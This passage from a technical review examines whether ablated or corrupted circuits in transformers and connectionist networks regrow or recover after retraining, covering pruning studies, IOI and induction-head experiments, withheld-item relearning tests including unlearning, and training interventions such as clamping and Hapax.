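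*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four smaller models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. After losing between an eighth and a quarter of their layers, all four kept at most 7% of their maths score and 5% of their score for calling software functions correctly. Many of these failures were formatting errors. The pruned Llama model, for example, produced a readable function call for only 6% of prompts. Retraining can fix the format without restoring the ability to choose the right function, and it sometimes teaches a format that the intact model handled badly. Dhoka and colleagues therefore cap recovery at 100%, even when a retrained model scores higher than the intact one.

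Their results also show how guessing can hide a loss. The pruned Llama kept 76% of its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but nothing remained once the researchers subtracted the 25% that guessing would earn. The intact model had scored only 7 percentage points above chance, so retraining had very little knowledge to restore, at least as measured by this test.

Dhoka and colleagues compared two ways of retraining on the same data, either training small matrices added to every layer or fully training only the last three layers. The two worked about equally well on Llama. On the other three models, training only the last layers restored 0.05 to 0.18 less, on a scale where 1 is the intact model.

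The positions of the removed layers suggest that recovery may depend on changing the layers next to them. In Llama, both removed layers were near the end, so the last three surviving layers lay on either side of the gap. In each of the other models, at least one removed layer was much earlier, and its neighbours stayed frozen. Four models are too few to confirm this, and the two methods also differed in learning rate and in how many weights they trained.

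Some compression methods decide in advance where the replacement will form. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which the researcher removes all but the last of a run of $n$ layers and trains that layer, $F$, to do the work of the whole run. If $h_p$ is the input to the run and $h_{p+n}$ is its original output, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert F(h_p) - h_{p+n} \rVert^2\,\right]$$

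Success would show that one layer can imitate several, but not where the network would have rebuilt the function if it had been retrained only on its original task of predicting text.

### What a restored score leaves unknown

Benchmarks measure the behaviour of a whole model, and recovery studies often use a narrow selection of them. *ShortOPD* (2026) notes that the evidence for standard retraining recipes comes mostly from tests in which the model has to recognise the right answer. It is therefore unclear whether retraining also restores the ability to generate one.

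The usual measures can be misleading, as pruning experiments on the IOI circuit show. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in 12 ways, without retraining, and examined the circuit each time. In one version, they removed 30% of the MLP neurons and left all 26 heads of the circuit untouched. The average logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48, and the right name had the higher logit in only 17.7% of prompts.

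The name-mover heads still copied names, but the wrong ones. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the name it should have copied. This failure did not show up in perplexity. The model's perplexity on a set of simple stories was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a model with 30% of its heads removed at random, even though the randomly pruned model's logit difference was only −0.71.

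It is less clear why the heads turned to the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this change to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but according to their description of the method, they removed the ones with the smallest weights.

If someone retrained this model and it produced the right names again, new name-mover heads might have formed, or the old ones might have begun to receive a usable signal again. In the second case, no head would have changed its role, and the repair would have taken place in the MLP blocks that supply the signal. The accuracy score and a list of the heads present in the circuit would be the same in both cases.

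### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have carried out the complete experiment on a pretrained language model, which would involve permanently ablating the heads of a known circuit, retraining the model, and then ablating the apparent replacements to confirm their role. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found none. Those searches didn't cover blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers also publish, so an informal attempt may exist.

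Computing power is unlikely to limit these experiments. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran all their tests of GPT-2 small on single cloud GPUs, and Schallon retrained the BLOOM heads on one consumer graphics card. The analysis may be harder, because it requires tracking every head in both the damaged model and an undamaged copy.

Schallon has released the repaired BLOOM models, so anyone could run a partial test by ablating the revived heads and measuring how much the models' predictions depend on them.

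## Evidence from relearning after corrupting training, unlearning and weight damage

A researcher can also destroy an ability while leaving every head and neuron in place, by training the model on wrong answers or adding random noise to its weights. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular knowledge, aims at the same result. The ability can then return in the same components. Nothing forces the network to use others, so these experiments are a poor test of whether other components can take over. They are better at showing how much of a circuit remains in the weights after the behaviour has gone.

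### Training GPT-2 small on wrong names

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small through damage of this kind and back. They generated 6,360 sentences from 15 templates and 100 names, and made three corrupted datasets of the same size. Each sentence began with a clause such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden", and the second clause varied:

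| Dataset | Second clause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mark gave flowers to Rebecca | None |
| Name moving | Mark gave flowers to Stephanie | A random name replaces the right answer |
| Subject duplication | Mark gave flowers to Mark | The repeated name replaces the right answer |
| Duplication | Tim gave flowers to Rebecca | A random name replaces the second *Mark* |

The duplication dataset had no noticeable effect on the circuit. The other two disabled it in different ways.

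When the name at the end of each training sentence is random, the best prediction gives every name about the same probability, and the model moved towards that. After three epochs on the name-moving data, Chhabra and colleagues tested it on a sentence about John and Mary. The logit for the right answer, "Mary", was 21.70, barely above 21.40 for "Elizabeth" and 21.34 for "Melissa", neither of which was in the sentence. The name-mover heads had stopped copying the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name but now steered them away from both names.

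After five epochs of training with subject duplication, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model now strongly favoured the wrong name. The name-mover head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered that of the right one. The negative name-mover heads, which had been lowering the right name's logit, now lowered the repeated name's. Mean-ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference.

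Chhabra and colleagues looked for the damage by running the original and corrupted models on the same sentences and inserting each corrupted head's attention pattern into the original model. Most of the heads with the largest effects belonged to the IOI circuit. They concluded that the corrupting training had altered existing heads without introducing new mechanisms. However, their appendix describes one newly involved head, L8H11, which began copying the repeated name after subject duplication.

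### What returned after clean training

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the corrupted models on the clean sentences, for three epochs after name moving and five after subject duplication. Performance recovered, and the original heads resumed their roles. L9H9 again attended to the right name and copied it, more strongly than in the original model. When run alone, the circuits found in the two retrained models reproduced 95% and 96% of the full model's logit difference. Both circuits included some heads that the original one lacked.

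In the same paper, Chhabra and colleagues also trained the original model on the clean sentences without corrupting it first, which provides a control. The logit difference rose to 6.32 after one epoch and 11.56 after three. Additional training would therefore have produced the extra strength of L9H9 seen after recovery even without the corruption.

New heads also joined the circuit in this undamaged model. L10H10, a backup name-mover head, became a full name-mover within three epochs, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The redundancy account predicts this kind of strengthening, but here it wasn't a response to the loss of the main name-movers, which were intact and improving. Some of the new heads in the recovered circuits may also have joined for reasons other than the damage.

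Even in the undamaged model, the original heads accounted for most of the enlarged circuit's logit difference. After three epochs that difference was 11.50, of which the new heads accounted for 2.2.

The recovery was slower than "a few epochs" suggests. With batches of ten sentences, three epochs is about 1,900 training steps, and the corrupting training took just as long at the same learning rate. Chhabra and colleagues define their circuit scores over sentences from the fine-tuning dataset, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the restored circuit handles other kinds of sentence.

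### The greater-than task

The same pattern appeared in a second circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 13. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years. In this circuit, attention heads detect the starting year and pass it to MLP blocks, which raise the logits of later years.

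Chhabra and colleagues corrupted the model by training it on sentences in which the war ended before it began. After three epochs the score was −97%. An automated search for the circuit no longer found most of its attention heads, including L9H1, which had attended to the starting year. MLP block 9 now favoured earlier years.

Three epochs on correct sentences brought the score to 94%. L9H1 was back in the circuit, attending strongly to the starting year as before, and MLP block 9 favoured later years again. An undamaged model given three epochs of the same training had reached 95%. With that as the reference level, the recovery fraction is

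$$R = \frac{94 - (-97)}{95 - (-97)} = \frac{191}{192} \approx 0.99$$

Recovery was almost complete by this measure, and it took place largely in the original components.

### Was the circuit rebuilt or only masked?

If corrupting training overwrites a circuit, clean training has to rebuild it. But the circuit's parts could also still work, with a change elsewhere preventing the network from using them. Clean training would then only have to undo the effect of that change. The final circuit would look the same in either case.

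Several details point towards masking. If the S-inhibition heads turn a name-mover head's attention away from both names, the head will stop producing the right name even if its value and output matrices have hardly changed. Wang and colleagues' copying test, which passes a name directly through those matrices, could check whether they still copy names in the corrupted model.

The reversed tasks also depend on much of the same information as the originals. A model must still find the 13 in 1713 to reliably continue with a year below 13, and it must still tell the two names apart to reliably choose the repeated one. In both cases, retraining could keep the surviving signal and change only how later components use it.

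L9H1's return to the circuit doesn't clearly show relearning. A circuit search can leave out an unchanged head because later components have stopped using its output. For the corrupted model, Chhabra and colleagues illustrate the attention of a different head, L8H1, which still focused on the starting year. If L9H1 also still attended to the year, it could have rejoined the circuit without relearning anything.

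Inserting corrupted attention patterns into the original model shows that the changed attention is enough to do damage. The reverse swap, inserting the original patterns into the corrupted model, would test whether normal attention is enough to repair it. If the model then immediately produced the right name, the name-movers would still have been able to copy. Masking is the more likely explanation for at least part of the loss, but the published experiments don't rule out substantial rebuilding.

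### Retraining on part of the lost material

Researchers can also separate the two explanations by withholding some of the lost material from retraining. Suppose a network has learnt 40 arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers, and damage makes it forget most of them. The researcher retrains it on 20 pairs and tests it on the other 20. The withheld numbers cannot be worked out from the retraining data, so if the network produces them again, information about them must have survived the damage.

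This test works only if one half can't be inferred from the other, and the IOI task doesn't meet that condition. A network retrained on sentences using half the names could learn the general rule and apply it to the rest, even if none of the old circuit survived. For a rule like this, the only evidence of survival would be better performance on the withheld half than that of a network that never had the circuit and was retrained on the same data.

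Testing two unrelated abilities could avoid the problem. A researcher could corrupt both the IOI and greater-than circuits in one copy of GPT-2 small, retrain it only on sentences about names, and test it on years. Those sentences don't teach a model how to order dates, so a return of the greater-than ability would be hard to explain as new learning. The experiment would still need a control, because further training on any ordinary text might weaken the corrupted behaviour by itself.

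In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported that after they damaged a Boltzmann machine's weights with noise, retraining it on some associations also improved others that they had left out of the retraining. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their connections.

### Plaut's lesioned reading network

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used the same test to study why some people with brain damage regain words they didn't practise in therapy. One patient, EE, relearned 12 irregularly spelled words, and his score on 12 similar words he hadn't practised rose from one correct to seven. Other patients improved only on the words they had practised, or not at all.

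Plaut's network learnt to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings. A direct pathway ran from the spelling units through an intermediate layer to 68 units that represented features of meaning. A "clean-up" pathway ran from the meaning units to another group of units and back, and turned a roughly correct pattern into the exact one.

Plaut removed connections at random, either 30% of those leaving the spelling units or 50% of those returning from the clean-up units. Either lesion cut accuracy to around 20%. He then split the words at random into two sets of 20, balanced so that both started with the same score, and retrained the network on one set for 50 passes. He repeated this with the sets swapped, starting from the same damaged weights, and averaged the results over 20 lesions at each site.

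| Lesion | Time for retrained words to pass 90% | Withheld words | Gain on withheld words as a share of gain on retrained words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up connections | Under 20 passes | From 20% to 68% | 0.61 |
| Connections from spelling units | Over 40 passes | No improvement | −0.02, not significantly different from zero |

The two lesions had reduced accuracy about equally, so the difference must lie in what the lost connections did. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up corrections, so when the network relearned clean-up from 20 words, the other 20 also improved. The connections from the spelling units have to turn words that look alike into unrelated patterns. *Cat* and *cot*, for example, have little in common in meaning, so relearning one doesn't help with the other. Plaut also lesioned the connections between these two stages, from the intermediate layer to the meaning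 units, and found that withheld words improved 24% as much as retrained ones.

The surviving direct pathway still held the arbitrary link between each spelling and its approximate meaning. Retraining repaired a shared later stage, and the repair could help every word whose link had survived. This resembles repair on the compositional account. The 68% therefore doesn't show that half the clean-up connections were unnecessary or had copies.

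A second simulation showed that the choice of retraining words also matters. Plaut generated 100 artificial words, half of them typical, with meanings close to a common prototype, and half unusual, with meanings further away. Retraining on the unusual words helped withheld words more than retraining on the typical ones did. Retraining on typical words even made performance on withheld unusual words worse. Plaut compares the words to scattered points, where the average of the outliers can lie near the centre but the average of the central points is far from any outlier. A researcher who retrains on an unrepresentative half could therefore miss information that survived. Plaut (1996) expanded this work into a longer article on a theory of rehabilitation.

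### Why shared weights bring back withheld items

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, explain the effect with a network that has two inputs, two weights ($w_a$ and $w_b$) and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs. The following numbers illustrate their argument.

Suppose the network has learnt to give the output 2 for each of two items:

- Item 1 has inputs (1, 0), so its output is $w_a$.
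- Item 2 has inputs (0.6, 0.8), so its output is $0.6w_a + 0.8w_b$.

Only the weights (2, 1) give the correct output for both items. Damage then adds 1 to each weight, making them (3, 2), so the output is 3 for item 1 and 3.4 for item 2.

Retraining on item 2 alone moves the weights in the direction of its inputs until its error is gone. The output has to fall by 1.4, so the new weights are

$$(3,\,2) - 1.4 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (2.16,\,0.88)$$

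Item 2's output is 2 again. Item 1's output has fallen from 3 to 2.16, close to the right answer, although retraining included no examples of it. Both items use $w_a$, so correcting that weight for item 2 mostly corrected item 1's output too.

Retraining on item 2 doesn't always improve item 1. If the damage had instead changed the weights to (3, 0), item 2's output would have been 1.8. Retraining on it would have moved the weights to (3.12, 0.16) and made item 1 slightly worse, with an output of 3.12. In both cases, however, retraining brings the weights closer to the original (2, 1). This is because all the weights that get item 2 right, including the original ones, lie on a straight line, and retraining moves the damaged weights to the nearest point on it. Getting closer to the original weights usually helps the other items that those weights encode.

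Stone and Jupp calculate that retraining one item improves performance on the other with probability 0.68, averaged over random two-weight networks. They also prove that this probability approaches 1 as networks grow, provided the numbers of retrained and withheld items grow in proportion to the number of weights.

The amount of improvement depends on how many weights the retrained items constrain. For random damage to a network with $n$ weights, where retraining covers $n_2$ items, their result implies

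$$\text{expected share of the withheld error removed} = \frac{n_2}{n}$$

The formula assumes that the network has at least as many weights as items. With 100 weights, retraining on 90 items removes an average of 90% of the error on withheld items. With 1,000 weights, retraining on the same 90 items removes only 9%, because most of the random disturbance is in directions that retraining on those items doesn't correct.

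This effect differs from ordinary generalisation, in which a network learns a rule from some examples and applies it to others, because the items in Stone and Jupp's proof are random and share no rule. As an extreme case, they suggest that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve a person's French, if the person had forgotten both and the same connections stored both. They also prove that training on new items of the same kind produces a smaller expected recovery than retraining on old ones. Training on new items can therefore serve as a control in a withheld-items experiment. If it produced a similar gain to retraining on old items, that would suggest the network had retained little of the original items.

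The proofs apply to linear networks damaged by random noise, so they don't predict how much a transformer will recover. They do show that weights shared by several items are enough to produce the effect without a backup mechanism.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied the withheld-items test to language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). When an unlearned model fails to answer a question, the fact may be gone from its weights, or training may have made it harder to reach. Asking ordinary questions can't distinguish these cases, so Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that the unlearning should have removed. They then tested the models on other facts from the same set that couldn't be guessed from the first group.

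Accuracy on the withheld facts that the models had learnt in pretraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The facts were chosen to be independent of one another, so the test meets the condition that the IOI task fails, and the models couldn't have learnt the withheld facts from the retraining data. Much of the information must therefore have remained in the weights. The 88% is a share of the original accuracy, not a recovery fraction, so it includes any accuracy that remained after unlearning and any correct guesses.

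Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning tests may overstate how thoroughly facts from pretraining are removed if they use facts newly taught by fine-tuning instead. Similarly, an experiment on an artificially added ability could understate how well an older circuit survives.

These results cover only unlearning methods available in 2024, and later methods may remove information more completely. The test can be applied to any method, though. It is stricter than checking for a low score right after unlearning, because the facts withheld from retraining must stay lost even after the model relearns related ones.

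Stone and Jupp's formula suggests that if unlearning had disturbed a language model's weights at random, retraining on a small set of facts would have removed very little of the disturbance, because the model has far more weights than the test has facts. A large recovery of the other facts is easier to explain if unlearning pushed the weights in a few directions that affected many facts together, since retraining on some facts would then reverse the shared change and restore the rest. This is an inference from a much simpler, linear model, but it fits the IOI results, where a change in the S-inhibition heads could prevent every name-mover head from copying the right name.

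### Surviving structure without a spare copy

When items withheld from retraining recover, some of the original learning must have survived the damage. This recovery is not evidence for the redundancy account, because it also occurs in the two-weight network, which has no spare component. In that network, one weight alone determines item 1, and both weights help to produce item 2. Item 1 recovers without being retrained because the damaged weights keep a trace of their old values and retraining on item 2 helps to correct them.

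If the damage had missed a spare copy of the circuit, the network would have kept much of the ability before any retraining. When a behaviour disappears and then returns with training, the surviving structure wasn't enough to produce it on its own. That structure might be a circuit whose input is blocked, a set of connections whose shared final stage is broken, or weights throughout the network that have shifted slightly. Plaut's clean-up lesions are an example of the second case, and retraining had to rebuild some of the damaged structure there.

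A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show that the damage erased everything. In Plaut's network, the words withheld from retraining stayed lost after damage near the spelling units, but 70% of the connections there remained and presumably still carried some information about those words. Retraining on other words didn't help the network use that information.

The main limitation of these experiments as evidence about regrowth is that all the networks could reuse their damaged components. A name-mover head that training has misdirected may need only small changes to its inputs, whereas permanent ablation takes its value and output matrices out of use. A more informative experiment would combine the two designs by permanently ablating a head that many stored facts depend on, retraining the network on half of those facts, and testing it on the other half. If the withheld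 facts came back, they must have survived outside the ablated head, and retraining would have needed to replace only the step they all shared.

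## Evidence from blocking components throughout training

A researcher can also block a component before training starts, train the rest of the network, and see which circuit forms. This helps to interpret failed repairs, because it shows whether the remaining architecture can learn the ability at all. It doesn't show how a trained network would repair the loss, because a new network has no surviving parts to reuse and no heads already trained for other functions.

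### Supplying perfect parts during training

Singh and colleagues developed a version of this method to study how induction circuits form in their small image-labelling network. Each sequence shows two labelled handwritten characters and then repeats one of them. The labels change randomly between sequences, so the network can't memorise them.

Accuracy first stalled at 50%, when the network had learnt to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence but not to pick the correct one. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label.

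To find out what caused the delay, the researchers used "clamping": at every training step, they overwrote some of the network's internal values with ideal ones and let training change everything else. For example, they could fix a second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so that the head only had to learn to copy it. Unlike ablation, which removes a part, clamping supplies a perfect one, so the network resembles a damaged circuit that has kept some parts and lost others.

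They kept one second-layer head active and varied what they supplied:

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A long plateau, then an abrupt improvement |
| A previous-token head's attention pattern | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | An abrupt improvement, lasting little more than a third as long |
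| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | A short plateau, then an improvement lasting about a quarter as long |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits cause the abrupt improvement: the first layer's previous-token step, the second layer's matching step and the copying step. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often treated copying as easy. The main result held for five random initialisations.

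The subcircuits also responded differently to the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when there were more labels, but neither change had the same effect on the other subcircuit. The simplest form of Dong's waiting-time law assumes that all missing parts are equally hard to form. These results suggest that a test of the law should measure how hard each part is to form on the data used for retraining.

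### Why missing partners slow learning

Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a toy model in which three learned quantities have to multiply to the right answer. Reduced to single numbers, with 1 as the right answer, the error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

How fast $a$ changes depends on $b$ and $c$. It moves directly toward its target when both are 1 and hardly changes when both are close to zero. The same is true of $b$ and $c$, each of which depends on the other two variables.

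Solving this equation gives the following times, in arbitrary units, for the product to reach one half when the missing parts start at a small value and the remaining parts stay at 1.

| Missing parts | Starting value 0.1 | Starting value 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Three | 9.1 | 99 |

Each additional missing part makes retraining take several times longer, although nothing in the model is random. Dong's law predicts a similar pattern for a different reason, which is that the missing parts have only a small chance of all forming together. Retraining times that rise steeply with the number of missing parts would therefore support the view that a circuit's parts depend on one another, but they wouldn't show that repair depends on chance.

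Variation between runs could help separate the two explanations, luck and gradual learning. Dong's law predicts that recovery times will vary widely even when only the order of the training data differs, whereas in the toy model the same starting values always give the same recovery time. Singh and colleagues found little or no difference when they varied the data order, which favours gradual learning over luck in their network.

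### Connecting a new part to the old ones

A simpler way to supply the first layer is to take it from a trained network and freeze it. Singh and colleagues tried this with first layers from three networks, all of which had learnt the task and had several previous-token heads. The new second layer learnt much faster with the first layer from the network that shared its random initialisation than with either of the other two.

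The three first layers performed the same function but apparently wrote their results into different directions in the residual stream. A second layer that starts out poorly matched to those directions has to learn which directions to read from. This supports the compositional account's claim that repair involves reconnecting parts as well as building them, and suggests that reconnecting them can be slow.

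The circuit in the trained network had more necessary parts than are usually described. Besides the three previous-token heads, the first layer had five heads that helped with copying. When the researchers removed these five but held the second layer's attention patterns at their normal values, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%, because those heads mainly determine where the second layer attends, which the experiment held fixed. A researcher who counted only the previous-token and induction heads would therefore underestimate how many parts a damaged circuit is missing.

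Clamping can also lead a network to a different method. In one test, Singh and colleagues fixed one second-layer head's attention on the wrong label and left the other heads free. The network learnt the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. When they split the head's attention equally between the two labels, the network ignored that head and built the usual circuit from the others. Networks whose fixed head attended mostly, but not entirely, to the wrong label did less well on pairs of labels held out of training. Testing on held-out pairs could therefore help show when a retrained network has learnt a less general method than the original.

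### Why removing one head at a time misleads

When the researchers ablated the eight second-layer heads one at a time in the finished network, only removing Head 3, the strongest, made a visible difference. The other seven together match Head 3's accuracy of about 98%, so ablating single heads could wrongly suggest that those seven have little to do with the task.

Singh and colleagues measured the contributions of individual heads more clearly by switching off the rest of the second layer. Head 2 alone scored 75% and Head 5 alone scored 65%, compared with the 50% that a network can get by picking either label in the sequence. The contributions add up, since the prediction error fell each time they switched on another head, whether or not Head 3 was present. In the intact network, the extra contributions barely raise accuracy because it is already close to 100%.

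The 98% result supports the redundancy account. It also means that removing Head 3 from the finished network and retraining would be a poor test of regrowth, since only about 2% of answers would be left to correct. Removing all the useful second-layer heads would test whether a new one forms, but if every head contributes, this would leave no second-layer attention. A practical compromise would be to keep one or two of the weakest heads and see whether they take on the full role.

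The researchers also examined whether the weaker heads form to correct the errors that stronger heads leave. If so, they should do especially well on the 1,553 of 78,400 sequences that Head 3 gets wrong on its own. Head 5 scored 56% on these, compared with 65% on the full set, so these sequences may be harder. But Heads 1 and 5 were best at copying the two labels that Head 3 copied least reliably. Singh and colleagues leave the question open. The heads may be partly specialised, in which case the others would not quite make up for the loss of one.

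The training runs with one active head, described earlier, showed that none of the eight heads is indispensable. A follow-up trained Head 3 with one other head at a time, and almost any pair learnt nearly as fast as the full network. But heads didn't form in the full network in order of how fast they learnt alone. Head 1 formed second, even though it was the third slowest alone. How fast a head learns alone may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would take over after an ablation.

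### Training only three numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, restricted training much more severely. Their network has two attention layers with one head each, and its task is again to find the label that goes with a repeated item. In their main test, the network has 28,672 weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, training changes those weights in only 19 independent ways, each described by one number.

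By the end of training, three of the 19 numbers were much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction circuit. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item. The third sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit still formed, slightly sooner than in the unrestricted network, so the other 16 ways of changing the weights did not help in this setting.

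The circuit also formed in a fixed order. The output step came first, then matching, and the previous-token step came last. The reason is that untrained attention still carries some information, because it averages everything it can see:

1. The average over the sequence includes the right label, so passing labels to the output reduces the error a little.
2. Each label's average over earlier positions includes its own item, so the second layer can begin to match items using this weak signal.
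3. Once matching and output work, attending to the previous item brings a large improvement, and training quickly strengthens that step.

This contradicts one assumption behind the waiting-time law, that an incomplete circuit provides no benefit, because each step here helps slightly before the next one exists. For a context with $N$ item-label pairs, the total time grows in proportion to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long. If the same holds for repair, researchers should keep the context length fixed when they compare retraining times.

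The result supports the compositional account in that the finished circuit needs all three parts. It can't test the redundancy account, because each layer has only one head and therefore no spare. The design also makes repair look easier than it probably is. The network stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a shared stream, and the three trainable numbers already specify which outputs each step reads. This avoids the difficulty of connecting new parts to old ones, which slowed learning in the transplanted networks. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every training step uses the whole data distribution, although ordinary training produced a similar weight structure in the experiments.

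### Removing the reward for copying

Another way to prevent a circuit from forming is to leave every component working but change which predictions count during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a one-billion-parameter model with the Pythia architecture. Their method, Hapax, ignores the model's error wherever an induction circuit could have predicted the right token. If *vex lamp* has already appeared in a passage, for example, the prediction of *lamp* after the next *vex* doesn't count. The model still reads the repeated text. Hapax ignored the error on about 32% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

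The Hapax model was much worse at copying. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model trained without signal from the same number of randomly chosen positions reached 93.5%, so less training signal overall can't explain the difference. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was still 66% lower than the normal model's.

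In the normal model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly above 0.8 during training. In the Hapax model, only one head's score passed 0.8, and it rose gradually. Many of the Hapax model's heads that still matched prefixes didn't copy the token they attended to. Six of the ten with the highest matching scores lowered that token's probability, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

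The design of Hapax probably explains this reversal. It excludes every position where the right token has already followed the current token earlier in the passage. At the remaining positions, copying an earlier continuation is therefore always wrong, though a head that finds this continuation can still be useful if it helps to rule the token out. Because Hapax penalises copying, its results don't show how many induction heads would form if training neither rewarded nor penalised it.

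Some of the remaining matching may also come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which contained previous-token information, from the partly trained normal model and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest were also among the top five at the end of normal training. Which head takes on a role therefore seems to depend partly on tendencies present before training.

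### Which abilities survived

Şahin and colleagues then tested whether the model could still learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In 34 of the tasks, the correct answer usually did not appear in the examples. For instance, the model might have to name a country's capital after seeing five other countries with their capitals. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the researchers also ran a version in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question.

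| Test | Normal model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| 34 tasks, average | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right answer absent from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

On average, the Hapax model did about as well as the normal one on the standard version, despite losing most of its ability to copy, but it was better at translation and grammar tasks and much worse at classifying whole texts. The normal model evidently relied on copying labels to classify sentiment, since its sentiment score fell to nearly zero when the right label was missing from the examples.

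The version without the right answer penalises any model that copies an answer from the examples, and the Hapax model was trained not to copy. Its higher average in that version therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of stronger general ability. It is safer to conclude that many of these abilities can develop without the usual sudden appearance of induction heads.

A stricter version of Hapax also excluded repeats of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which removed more than half of the training signal. The average fell to 10.9% on the standard tasks and 12.8% when the right answer was absent from the examples, so the model kept some abilities but performed clearly worse. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from less copying and how much from less training on everything else.

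Şahin and colleagues report similar trends for ordinary Hapax in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their main results at one billion parameters come from a single random seed, though two more runs with different seeds, numerical precision and hardware gave similar results.

These results provide little evidence about whether the induction circuit has spare copies. The surviving abilities seem to depend on other circuits, including function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. These heads still formed under Hapax, and the model's performance depended on them. In an ablate-and-retrain experiment, a good score on few-shot tasks is therefore weak evidence that an induction circuit has regrown. A test on repeated random tokens is much more specific.

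### Heads that match but carry little of the load

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by giving models extra training in copying. They trained models with about 130 million, 500 million and one billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short passages in which 20 random tokens appear twice. These passages were frequent at the start and became rarer until they disappeared. They trained other models on ordinary text alone for the same number of steps.

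At the two smaller sizes, the extra practice produced induction heads two or three layers earlier but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At one billion parameters, the models trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of simple tasks such as choosing a word from a list or changing its capitalisation.

To find out how much the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the simple tasks.

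| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | Extra copying: induction heads | Extra copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, ablating the induction heads did more damage in the model trained on ordinary text than in the one given extra copying practice. Sabry and Belz suggest that early copying practice recruits several heads, which then remain as redundant backups. The evidence is not entirely consistent with this, because at 500 million parameters the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones was larger with extra copying (14.1 percentage points) than without it (10.4). The 17% gain from removing random heads in the smallest model also suggests that these measurements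 are noisy.

The result at one billion parameters doesn't quite fit the paper's title either, because the models trained on ordinary text had stronger early induction scores and more heads with a positive score. The smallest model is therefore the clearest case of strong scores with little effect.

Even in that model, a small loss in performance after ablation could mean that several heads can do the same job, or that the heads match tokens without contributing much to these tasks. Removing the induction heads in increasingly large groups could distinguish these explanations, because performance should collapse only if the heads can replace one another. Sabry and Belz didn't run this test. They also examined only finished models, so they couldn't see whether the supposed backups formed early.

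Some of their models were also trained to copy the tokens in reverse order. No head developed more than a very weak tendency to do this, and the highest score was about 0.04. Adding examples of a lost ability to the retraining data may therefore not be enough to make a head take on the missing role.

### From a new network to a trained one

A trained network that loses one part of a circuit has an advantage over a new network because the other parts are still in place, much as they are when a researcher clamps them. The clamping experiments suggest that it should then learn the missing part quickly and fairly smoothly. But clamped parts are perfect and can't change, whereas the surviving parts of a damaged circuit may start to serve other uses before the network has learned a replacement.

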